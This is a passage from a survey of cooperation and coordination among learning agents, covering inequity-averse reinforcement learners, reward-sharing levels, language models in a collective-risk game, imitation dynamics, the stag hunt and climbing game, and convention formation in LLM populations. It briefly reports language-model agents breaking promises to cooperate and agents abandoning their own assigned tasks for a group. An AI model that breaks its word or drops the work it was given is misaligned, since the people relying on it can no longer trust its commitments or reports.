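where r_i is the player's own payoff and both sums run over the other players. The first penalty applies when others are ahead and the second when the player is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 while the other gets 0, so the defector's utility is 3 − 3β. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 with no inequality, so guilt sustains cooperation if β exceeds 1/3. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −3α and defecting is worth 1, so the player defects. Unlike the agent with w = 0.4, this player cooperates only if it expects the other to do so.

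Rewards in a Markov game arrive at different times, and an agent that has just eaten an apple is not necessarily better off than one that will eat an apple a moment later. Hughes and colleagues therefore had each agent compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

e_t = γλ e_(t−1) + r_t

Here γ is the discount factor and λ helps set how fast the rewards fade. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β has a larger effect than its size suggests, because an apple stays in the running total for many steps and can add to the penalty at each one.

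The experiments placed groups of five agents in two simulated worlds where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the field to clear waste from a river, and cleaning earns no direct reward. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more are left nearby, and never regrow in an area stripped bare. In both worlds, agents can fine each other. An agent that imposes a fine loses 1, and its target loses 50.

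Selfish learners did badly in both worlds. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. An agent that is ahead can quickly discover that cleaning reduces its guilt, because cleaning produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help, since a fine can discourage an agent from eating apples but doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

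In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among the five could keep the orchard alive by fining those that overharvested. However, the group lost a large part of its gains to fines. Each fine subtracts 51 from the group's total reward, as much as 51 apples would add, so a healthy orchard does not by itself show that the group is better off.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefits disappeared, so the method works partly because it makes the problem easier to learn. A selfish learner has trouble connecting the apples it eats now with an empty orchard much later, while guilt or a fine comes immediately.

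Guilt worked in Cleanup only if a large proportion of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues described their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Envy works when fewer agents have it, but envious agents do not restrain themselves for the benefit of others. In a separate two-player game, they pressed a button that removed a richer neighbour's apples, which made the outcome more equal but gained them no apples.

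### How much self-interest a dilemma allows

Designers who want restraint need to know how much of it a given situation requires. Willis and his co-authors proposed a measure called the self-interest level in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, and Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, extended it to Markov games. They imagine that n agents agree in advance to share their rewards. Each keeps a proportion s and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

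R′_i = s R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ R_j

where the sum runs over the other agents. The self-interest level is the largest s at which every agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do. With two agents, s is the same as 1 − w, so the level for the Prisoner's Dilemma above is 2/3. A low level means that the agents must share a lot. It cannot fall below 1/n in a social dilemma, because at that point all agents receive the same amount and each benefits from anything that raises the total.

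In a simple public goods game, the level follows directly from the payoffs. Suppose that each of n agents can put 1 into a fund, which multiplies the money by k and divides it equally. A contributor loses 1 and everyone, including the contributor, gains k/n. After the exchange of rewards, the contributor's own change is

s(k/n − 1) + (1 − s)k/n = k/n − s

so contributing pays if s is less than k/n. With seven agents and k = 3, they can each keep up to about 43% of their rewards.

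Markov games are usually too complex for such a calculation, so Willis and colleagues estimated the level by training agents. They first trained one agent alone, then added others until the environment was full, with each agent keeping its own rewards. These agents learned how the environment worked and had an incentive to behave selfishly. The researchers then lowered s in steps, training for another 9,000 episodes at each step, with five random seeds. Their estimate was the largest s at which the total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any s. Starting with selfish policies makes the test harder, so if the agents still become cooperative at some s, their cooperation probably doesn't depend on a lucky start.

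They applied the method to three environments from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent tests.

| Environment | Agents | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, since it is not a social dilemma |

The first two resemble Harvest and Cleanup. In a group of seven, an apple that an agent picks itself is worth about 2.5 times as much to it as one picked by any particular neighbour when s = 0.29, and twice as much when s = 0.25.

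In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents managed the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. Seven agents collected a total of 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. The higher total avoided the worst outcome but was still less than one agent had collected alone, and far from the best outcome. In Clean Up, the average was 4,613 at s = 0.25 and 4,173 at s = 0.29. Willis and colleagues counted the second figure as worse because its p-value of 0.06 was below their cutoff of 0.1. With the common cutoff of 0.05, Clean Up would have had the same estimate as Commons Harvest, so the difference between the two games' estimates is uncertain.

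The estimates are also conservative. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had never met others, slightly higher values of s still led to cooperation, though more slowly. In both environments, agents trained at the estimated level did better than agents that shared everything equally. Full sharing can make it hard for an agent to learn which rewards came from its own work, and some agents may become idle.

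Recordings from Clean Up illustrate why it matters whether agents hand over their rewards or only care about each other. Before the agents exchanged rewards, three of them cleaned the river until apples appeared and then left to pick them. Afterwards, one became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples. If the other six each pick R apples and s is 0.25, the cleaner receives 0.75R and each picker 0.875R, so everyone shares in the gain. If the agents only cared about each other's rewards, with the same weights, they would behave the same way but the cleaner would get nothing.

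The result was different in Externality Mushrooms, where a red mushroom gives 1 to the agent that eats it and a green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. Each mushroom eaten causes more of the same colour to grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the new ones. Willis and colleagues found that even a selfish agent does best by eating green mushrooms, although red ones give it more immediately, and that the group's total was highest when one agent used the less cooperative policy. Agents that trained in the full group from the start nevertheless ate almost only red mushrooms, because the benefit of green ones came too late for them to learn the connection. Making these agents care about each other would not address this learning problem.

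### Language models in a collective-risk game

Language models can appear to restrain themselves even though nobody has set a weight w for them. According to i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the research organisation METR documented cases in 2026 in which agents gave up their own chances of completing a task to benefit a group. A game with known payoffs makes it easier to check whether such behaviour helps anyone and whether it depends on the circumstances.

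*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game originally designed to study how groups respond to climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, and then everyone sees who contributed what. Players keep their remaining units at the end unless the pool is short of 120, in which case they lose everything with probability p. Contributions are never refunded.

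An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes it, each player ends up with 20, and if nobody contributes anything, each ends up with 40(1 − p) on average. Reaching the target is worthwhile for the group only if p is above 1/2. At p = 0.9, each player gets 20 instead of an average of 4. Equal contributions are also an equilibrium at that risk, since a player who stops contributing when the others contribute exactly 100 causes the group to miss the target. Contributing at high risk can thus be purely selfish. At p = 0, contributing the equal share leaves a player with 20 units instead of 40 and benefits nobody.

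Huynh and colleagues tested five models in 3,950 games. In 550 of these, six copies of the same model played together at eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. Another 900 games also used six copies of the same model, but with different instructions or settings, or with added questions. In 1,000 games, a model played with five scripted partners, and in the remaining 1,500, two models shared a group. The researchers ran ten games for each combination of conditions.

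The next table gives the average number of units each player paid at zero risk, first with the original instructions and then with a stated selfish goal. The last two columns cover all eleven risk levels with the original instructions.

| Model | Paid at zero risk | Paid at zero risk with selfish goal | Games reaching the target | Attainable payoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
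| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna paid even when the risk was zero. Four of them paid about 20 units at every positive risk level, from 10% to 100%. Grok 4.20 paid much more. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games at a risk of 90% and in none at 10%.

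Paying at 10% risk could reflect great caution, since a player may prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40. Caution can't explain paying at zero risk, where the choice is between a certain 20 and a certain 40. Concern for the others can't explain it either, since they gain nothing from the payment. Huynh and colleagues call this pattern a default. It resembles restraint because the players give up payoff, but at zero risk they don't do it for anyone's benefit.

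The models behaved very differently in ways that the success rates don't show. Groups of Grok 4.20 reached the target by about round 7 on average, after which each player contributed another 13 units with no benefit. Qwen3-235B players nearly always contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds, and then 95% of them contributed nothing in the last round. Their groups typically had 108 units before that round. They reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, but would have reached it in all 110 if every player had repeated its previous contribution.

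The original instructions called the pool a "climate account", told the group it must reach the target, and twice hinted at an equal split. Removing the hints did not reduce any model's contributions. Qwen3-235B paid more without them and began to reach the target, but it overpaid so much that its average payoff halved. Neutral wording also made little difference at zero risk. Contributions did change when a paragraph told each player that only its own final cash payoff mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then paid almost nothing at zero risk, though they still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions changed substantially with the level of risk, from 7.7 units at 10% to 20.1 at 90%.

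An explicit goal can thus remove much of the apparent restraint. Similarly, most models in *CoopEval* defected in single rounds when told to maximise their own points. But Huynh and colleagues tested only one version of the selfish instruction and no instruction to maximise the group's payoff, so their models may have responded to having a clear goal rather than to its being selfish.

Misunderstanding the payoffs does not fully explain the models' contributions. In separate calls, Huynh and colleagues asked whether paying the equal share and reaching the target earned more on average than paying nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but their contributions barely changed.

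### Responses to partners

In the scripted games, the five partners always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average. The best response is to pay nothing if the partners always pay 0, because one player can't reach the target alone, or if they always pay 4, because they reach it without help. With the other two kinds of partner, the best response is to pay nothing at low risk and 20 units at high risk.

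The models found an optimal sequence in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of those the optimum was the equal share that they tended to contribute anyway. This test is somewhat harsh, because nobody had told the models that their partners followed a script. Contributing at first to see whether others join in can be reasonable, but contributing after the outcome is settled is harder to defend. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed at most 1.1 units on average after that point. Qwen3-235B wasted 12.1 units with partners that never contributed and 8.1 with partners that always contributed 4, while Grok 4.20 wasted 11.1 and 16.2 respectively. The prompt did not display the running total, so arithmetic mistakes may account for some of this waste.

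The models did react to their partners, despite the paper's title. When the partners contributed fixed amounts, partner type explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Risk would explain half of the variation for a player that always chose the best response, so the models adapted to only part of what mattered. Qwen3-235B also adapted in an odd direction, contributing more when its partners contributed nothing.

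An exact equal split can be fragile in mixed groups. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players never missed the target, but when Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games, usually because the Qwen player skipped its last payment. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to pay slightly more than necessary, so they could make up for a missed payment. One Grok 4.20 player was enough for five Qwen3-235B players to succeed in most games. The Grok player contributed more than the others and so had a lower expected payoff, which is always true of a player who contributes more than another in the same group, unless both are certain to lose everything.

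Generous players also allowed others to contribute less. When Grok 4.20 held five of the six places, the remaining player, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed only 10.5 units on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 also contributed less than an equal share, mainly because they stopped once the pool was full.

### Whether restraint spreads

Restrained agents would be less exposed to exploitation if their behaviour spread. It could spread if people or programs copied whichever agents earn the most, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma such copying works against restraint. If a proportion q of a large population always cooperates and the rest always defect, and agents meet at random, a cooperator earns 2q on average and a defector earns 1 + 2q. Defectors earn 1 more however many cooperators there are, so copying the highest earners leads to a population of defectors.

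The collective-risk game is different because one missed payment can ruin the whole group, including the player who missed it. If five players each pay 20 units and a sixth pays 18, the pool has 118 units and the group misses the target. At a risk of 90%, the five can expect 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. The sixth would have had 20 if it had paid 2 more, but its expected payoff is still higher than the others'.

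If these six are the entire population, imitation favours the player who ruined the group. Suppose the same player instead belongs to a population of 30, where the other 29 contribute their full, equal share and groups of six form at random. Each of the 29 then has a 5 in 29 chance of being grouped with that player. They average about 16.9 units, against 2.2 for that player, so imitation now favours contributing the equal share.

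Huynh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated imitation with the payoffs from their games. An agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

where Δ is how much more the other earns on average. The probability is 50% if they earn the same and about 73% if the other earns 1 unit more. In a population of six, the process favoured Qwen3-235B, which paid the least relative to its partners. At 90% risk, groups of the models that imitation selected reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for a model chosen at random. In a population of 30, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%, and the switch already happened at seven or eight agents. At 10% risk, Qwen3-235B won in both populations. The winners also changed when imitation depended only weakly on payoffs or when Huynh and colleagues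 removed one of the models, so the result does not establish that equal sharing generally survives in large populations.

Restraint could also spread if agents that cooperate gave others a reason to do the same. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, tested this in a simulation where groups of five play a public goods game. Each player can contribute 1 to a fund that multiplies the money by r and divides it equally. If N of the other four contribute, a player gets

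r(N + 1)/5 − 1 by contributing, and rN/5 by holding back.

Contributing changes a player's own payoff by r/5 − 1, which doesn't depend on N. With r = 3, a player is 0.4 better off holding back, whether all the others contribute or none do. Making some of the others contribute raises everybody's payoff but doesn't give any player a new reason to contribute.

In the simulation, 1,024 players each had a probability of contributing. Those that earned more had more offspring, and occasional mutations changed the probabilities. Hintze and Adami replaced some of each player's partners with AI agents and ran the process for 10,000 generations. When the agents always contributed, the players evolved as they had without them, and contributed only if r was at least about 5. When the players could set the agents' behaviour, they evolved to make the agents contribute while withholding their own contributions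 whenever r was too low.

Cooperation became easier only when the agents copied the player at the centre of the group. If a proportion ρ of the four partners are such agents, contributing brings in 4ρ further contributions on average, so it pays if

r ≥ 5 / (4ρ + 1)

If half the partners copy the player, the threshold drops from 5 to about 1.7. The copying partners are not restrained in the sense used here, because their generosity depends on what the player does. The model assumes that they copy without errors and that the player gets the benefit in the same round.

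The players in the simulation are evolving probabilities, not people, although Michigan State University's news release *Can AI make society less selfish?* describes the agents as overriding "natural human greed". The players have no sense of fairness and can't feel obliged to return a favour. The finding that unconditional cooperators didn't change other players' behaviour follows from the payoffs and might not hold for people.

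Results from experiments with people are less uniform. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) concluded in *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* that behaviour rather than identity drives cooperation in groups of three people and one bot playing a repeated public goods game. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) found in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* that groups in a collective-risk game cooperated more and succeeded more often when people let an artificial agent play for them. The improvement was smaller when people played alongside agents instead.

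The most direct comparison comes from *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), an experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents after exchanging messages. The researchers gave the agents selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate with them about as often as with other people, even though these agents sometimes broke their promises to cooperate. People therefore did not necessarily cooperate more with a more generous partner.

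## Learning to coordinate when interests agree

Two agents that both do best at the same outcome can still settle for a worse one, even though neither has to give anything up for the other.

### Stag or hare

In one version of the stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 if they both go after the stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0, and one who hunts hares gets 3 whatever the other does.

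| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stag/Stag and Hare/Hare are both equilibria. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability q, hunting stag yields 4q on average and hunting hare yields 3, so stag is better only if q is above 3/4.

Hunting the stag together is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because both hunters get more than they would by both hunting hares. Hunting hares is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, risk dominance depends on how much a player loses by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. A hunter who abandons the joint stag hunt loses 1, while one who abandons the hares loses 3, so hunting hares is the safer choice. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects a payoff of 2 from hunting the stag and 3 from hunting hares.

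Learners usually end up with hares too. Let p and q be the two hunters' probabilities of going for the stag. The first hunter's average payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), which rises with p if q is above 3/4 and falls if it is below. If both keep adjusting their probabilities to raise their own payoffs, at the same speed, they learn to hunt the stag only if p + q starts above 1.5, which is true of one-eighth of possible starting pairs. Hunters who start at 0.9 and 0.65 learn to hunt the stag, although the first hunter's probability falls at first, while those who start at 0.8 and 0.65 end up with hares.

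The threshold can be even higher. In a game from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), each of two agents either makes a query, which reduces its payoff by 0.10, or works locally. Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if neither does. If only one queries, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. An agent therefore does better by querying only if its partner queries with a probability above 0.90, even though both get the most when they both query.

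### Which equilibrium lasts

Agents that occasionally try something at random can leave an equilibrium. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) studied a finite population whose members tend to switch to whichever action is earning more, but sometimes change their action by chance (a "mutation"). They found that in symmetric games with two actions and two strict equilibria, if mutations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium in the long run.

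This is because one equilibrium takes fewer mutations to upset. Suppose 21 hunters each play the stag hunt with the 20 others. If all hunt the stag, six have to switch to hares at the same time before the rest do better by following. If all hunt hares, 16 have to switch to the stag. If each hunter has a 1% chance of mutating per round, six simultaneous switches happen about 5 times in 100 million rounds, and 16 happen about twice in 10²⁸ rounds.

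A group that starts out hunting stag would keep doing so for about 20 million rounds on average. That may be longer than anyone runs the system, so the result may not predict what the group does. The result also depends on mutations being equally likely at both equilibria. If successful stag hunters made only one mistake in a million, six simultaneous mistakes would be rarer than 16 at the ordinary rate, and the group would spend most of its time hunting stag.

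### The climbing game

The hunters' interests do not coincide completely, since a hunter left alone gets less than the one who leaves. Learning can fail even when agents always receive the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the number in the table for that pair of actions.

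| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, but independent learners cannot see the table. At first they choose more or less at random, so each learns an action's average result against a random partner. For the agent that chooses the row, action a averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3 = −6.33, b averages −5.67 and c averages 1.67, so the action needed for the best result looks like the worst one. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The agent judges an action by how it does with many different partner actions instead of with the one that fits it best.

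Both agents therefore drift towards c, for a reward of 5. The row agent then finds that b earns 6 against c. Once it switches to b, the other agent finds that it can earn 7 by playing b too, and both stay there. To reach 11, both would have to switch to a at the same time, because if only one switches, they receive −30. If the partner divides its other choices equally between b and c, the row agent prefers a only when the partner already plays a more than about 61% of the time.

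Seeing a partner's actions helps learners coordinate only modestly. Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which record a separate value for every combination of actions. A joint-action learner can learn that a/a is worth 11, but it chooses its own action by averaging over what it expects its partner to do, so its estimates are much the same as an independent learner's. In a simple game that gave a reward of 10 for matching actions and nothing otherwise, both kinds soon coordinated, and the joint-action learners were only somewhat faster.

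Claus and Boutilier also used what they called the penalty game to show how the severity of a mistake affects learning. Two of the game's nine combinations of actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the players receive a negative reward k if each picks an action from a different good combination. The rest give 0. With a partner who acts at random, an action that could lead to 10 averages (10 + k)/3 and the safe action averages 2/3, so the safe action looks better once k is below −8. In their experiments, learners became less likely to find either good combination as the penalty grew.

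### Ignoring bad news

An agent may receive a low reward because its action was bad, or only because its partner was exploring. The second cause becomes more common in larger groups. If each of ten agents explores 5% of the time, at least one is exploring in about 40% of rounds. Several variants of Q-learning therefore give low rewards less weight. Let d be the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the agent's current estimate.

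| Method | If d is positive | If d is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | add αd | add αd |
| Optimistic | add d | change nothing |
| Hysteretic | add αd | add βd, with β smaller than α |
| Lenient | add αd | add αd with probability e^(−KT), otherwise change nothing |

An optimistic learner remembers the best result each action has produced. In the climbing game, the row agent's estimates become 11 for a, 7 for b and 5 for c, so it chooses a. Optimism alone isn't enough for the penalty game, where two actions both have an estimate of 10 and the agents might choose different ones. Distributed Q-learning, Martin Lauer and Martin Riedmiller's name for the optimistic method, therefore adds a rule that an agent changes its choice only when it finds something better. Because the agents receive the same reward, they both get their first 10 in the same round and both keep the actions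 they chose in it.

A hysteretic learner lowers its estimates after worse-than-expected rewards more slowly than it raises them after better-than-expected ones. With learning rates of α = 0.1 for increases and β = 0.01 for decreases, the row agent's estimates against a random partner settle where the upward and downward corrections balance, at about 6.7 for a, 4.8 for b and 4.2 for c. The estimates now rank the actions correctly, although the partner is still choosing at random.

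A lenient learner starts out optimistic, often ignoring low rewards, and takes more of them into account as it gains experience. *Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2023) describes a version in which each action has a temperature that falls as the agent uses it. With the constant K set to 2, the agent takes a low reward into account about 14% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 82% at a temperature of 0.1. The hope is that by the time the agent pays attention to low rewards, its partner will have stopped experimenting.

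*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) compares ordinary, optimistic and hysteretic learners with recursive FMQ, which tracks both the average and the best reward for each action and gives the best reward more weight the more often it occurs. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which the agents learned the best combination. In the partly random climbing game, the reward for b/b is 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a steady 7. In the fully random game, every reward varies.

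| Method | Penalty game, k = −100 | Climbing game | Partly random | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97 | 16 | not tested | not tested |
| Optimistic | 100 | 100 | 7 | not tested |
| Hysteretic | 100 | 100 | 82 | 0 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 | 100 | 100 | 58 |

Optimistic learners fail in the partly random game because they keep the payoff of 14 and ignore the zeros, so they rate b above a. Hysteretic learners make the same mistake less often. Recursive FMQ did best, but it works only in games with a single state. Matignon and colleagues left out lenient learners because they are hard to tune and had done about as well as the original FMQ in earlier work.

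The 97% success rate for ordinary learners is misleading because it depended on how quickly they stopped exploring. Matignon and colleagues multiplied an exploration setting by a fixed factor after every round. The agents succeeded in 96.6% of trials with a factor of 0.997, 61.7% with 0.99, and none with 0.9. Someone who doesn't already know the best combination would have trouble choosing the right factor.

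The ranking also changed in larger environments. In one test, two predators had to catch a randomly moving animal on a 10 × 10 grid, one stepping onto its square while the other stood next to it. Both gained 10 for a capture and lost 50 for a collision or an attack without support. After long training, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and optimistic ones about 25. A method called WoLF-PHC, which changes its policy slowly when it is doing well and quickly when it is doing badly, also reached about 40, although it had never found the best combination in the climbing game. Ordinary learners had learned to avoid penalties at the expense of the joint task. They incurred the fewest penalties, 2,325 over the last 1,000 trials compared with 3,333 for hysteretic learners, but also caught the fewest animals.

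In a simulated surface where 270 actuators had to push an object to a target, ordinary learners did about as well as hysteretic ones. After 300 trials they needed around 20 steps, compared with about three for the best possible policy. Optimistic learners failed because the actuators sometimes moved at random. A designer therefore needs to know the source of noise in the rewards, because optimism helps when partners are still learning but hurts when the noise comes from the environment.

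### Training together, acting apart

Designers who control all the agents can train them together. In centralised training with decentralised execution, one program can use every agent's observations and actions during training, even if each agent later has to act on its own observations. The program could learn a value for every combination of actions and pick the highest, which would immediately find the 11 in the climbing game. But the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of agents. Matignon and colleagues point out that if seven agents have six actions each, learning separately requires a total of 42 values per state, while learning a value for every combination requires 6⁷, or 279,936.

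Value factorisation avoids this growth by building the group's value out of one value per agent. In value decomposition networks, a method that Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, the group's value is a sum:

Q_total = Q_1(o_1, a_1) + Q_2(o_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(o_n, a_n)

Each Q_i is a neural network that receives only agent i's observation o_i and action a_i. After every step, the program compares Q_total with the shared reward plus the discounted value of what comes next, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the difference. After training, the agents no longer need the sum, because if each picks the action with the highest value in its own network, their choices together maximise the total.

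The method also helps agents work out how much each contributed to the team's reward. Suppose the team receives a reward of 4 when one robot delivers its crate and 2 when another does. An independent learner in the first robot receives sometimes 4 and sometimes 6 for delivering its crate, and it can't observe why. The combined program also observes what the second robot did, so it can learn to credit 4 to the first robot and 2 to the second.

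All this assumes a shared reward, a chance to train the agents together, and a value that is close to a sum of separate contributions. The climbing game does not meet the last condition. If all nine combinations are equally common in the training data, the sum that best fits the rewards gives a/a a value of −9.2 and c/c a value of 8.8. Both agents then choose c and get 5, so they have overgeneralised even though the program saw every combination. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a more flexible function, but the total still cannot fall when one agent's value rises. This prevents an agent's ranking of its own actions from depending on what the others do, as it must in the climbing game. Joint training also prepares agents only for the partners they trained with.

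### How language models form conventions

Sometimes several outcomes are equally good and the agents only need to choose the same one. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game. In each interaction, two language-model agents chosen at random from a population of 24 each picked one of ten letters. Each got 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent could see the results of its last five interactions, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger population.

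All four models formed a common convention, three of them within about 15 rounds. Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Agents also converged in groups of 200, and when choosing from all 26 letters. They mostly kept their letter after a match and switched after a failure. In a two-letter version, Llama 3.1 agents did so 99.4% and 97.3% of the time, respectively, after their first interaction.

These models were probably trained on text about coordination games, so they might be reproducing a known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points out in response that nothing in the game determines which letter should win. It also argues that sticking with the first successful choice, which a model had recommended when prompted about the game, would not be the best policy in a population with changing partners. The models are therefore unlikely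 to have memorised the outcome, though they may well have learned from text that it makes sense to repeat what worked.

All the agents gain by agreeing on a letter. If they choose among ten letters at random, they match a tenth of the time and average 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points per interaction. Once they agree, each gets 100 points per interaction, whichever letter they choose.

Yet the choice of letter was biased. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M had no significant preference in their first two interactions. By the third, they chose M 56% of the time, because they responded differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Such small differences add up as agents keep interacting, and M became the usual convention.

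Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that a population can even settle on the word its members initially favour less. They recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate populations far larger than they could run directly. For one pair of words, individual Llama agents preferred one word, but populations of six or more preferred the other. Results were also more predictable in larger populations. With GPT-4o and another pair, among simulations that reached agreement, the favoured word won 60% of the time with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically every time with 1,000.

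### Agreement without a reward

In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, agents came to agree although they gained nothing by it. In an earlier version of that study, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two arbitrary opinions, then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it everyone else's current opinion and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that their prompts did not tell them to follow the majority.

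For nearly all the models, one formula described the probability of choosing the first opinion:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here m is the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call β the majority force. If 60% of the group hold the first opinion, m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent then chooses that opinion about 60% of the time, so the majority doesn't grow. With β = 3, it chooses that opinion about 77% of the time, and the majority grows until most agents agree. All agents come to agree within a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group size. That threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

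In 20 simulations with 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. The majority force generally weakened in larger groups, so De Marzo and colleagues estimated the group size beyond which agreement becomes impractical. Their estimates were about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit up to 1,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The April 2025 preprint had little evidence at that size. Its only full simulation of 1,000 agents was a single run with GPT-4 Turbo, and the researchers inferred the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its measured majority force. All these models are several generations old.

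Larger groups found it harder to agree in the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, whereas in the simulations by Flint and colleagues they became more predictable and nearly always reached agreement. The experiments also differ in what an agent sees, which is a list that grows with the group in De Marzo and colleagues' work and the agent's own last five interactions, whatever the population size, in the naming game.

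Because this experiment has no payoffs, the agents neither gain nor lose by agreeing. If one of the opinions had been correct, following the majority would have helped when the majority started out right and hurt when it started out wrong.

### Settling on a worse convention

None of these experiments tested whether language models settle on a convention that brings a lower reward than another. All the words in the naming game bring the same reward, so a population does equally well even if it settles on a word its members initially disfavoured.

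The theory suggests that a population could get stuck on the worse of two words. Suppose that agents earned 100 for matching on word A and 60 for matching on word B, and lost 50 for failing to match. In a population that uses B, an agent that tried A alone would lose 50 instead of gaining 60. An agent that repeats whatever worked last time would not try A at all. Using A becomes worthwhile only when more than about 42% of the others use it.

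Trying for the better outcome is less risky in this game than in the stag hunt, because the penalty for a failed match is the same whichever word an agent chose. The better convention is therefore also the risk-dominant one, and in the model of Mailath and colleagues it would prevail in the long run. But in a population of 24, ten agents would have to switch to A at about the same time before the rest had a reason to follow, so this could take a very long time.

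A group of agents that always used A could shorten the wait. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested such committed minorities in populations that had already agreed on one of two equally good letters. The share needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population was using. The smallest share was one agent in a population of 48 Llama 3 agents. A committed minority could move a population to a better convention or a worse one.

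## Self-interested learners in social dilemmas

A committed minority can change a convention, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives self-interested agents no reason to follow.

### Why the gradient leads to defection

Suppose that one agent cooperates with probability p and the other with probability q. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, each agent starts with 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 when the other cooperates. The first agent's average payoff is therefore

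1 − p + 2q

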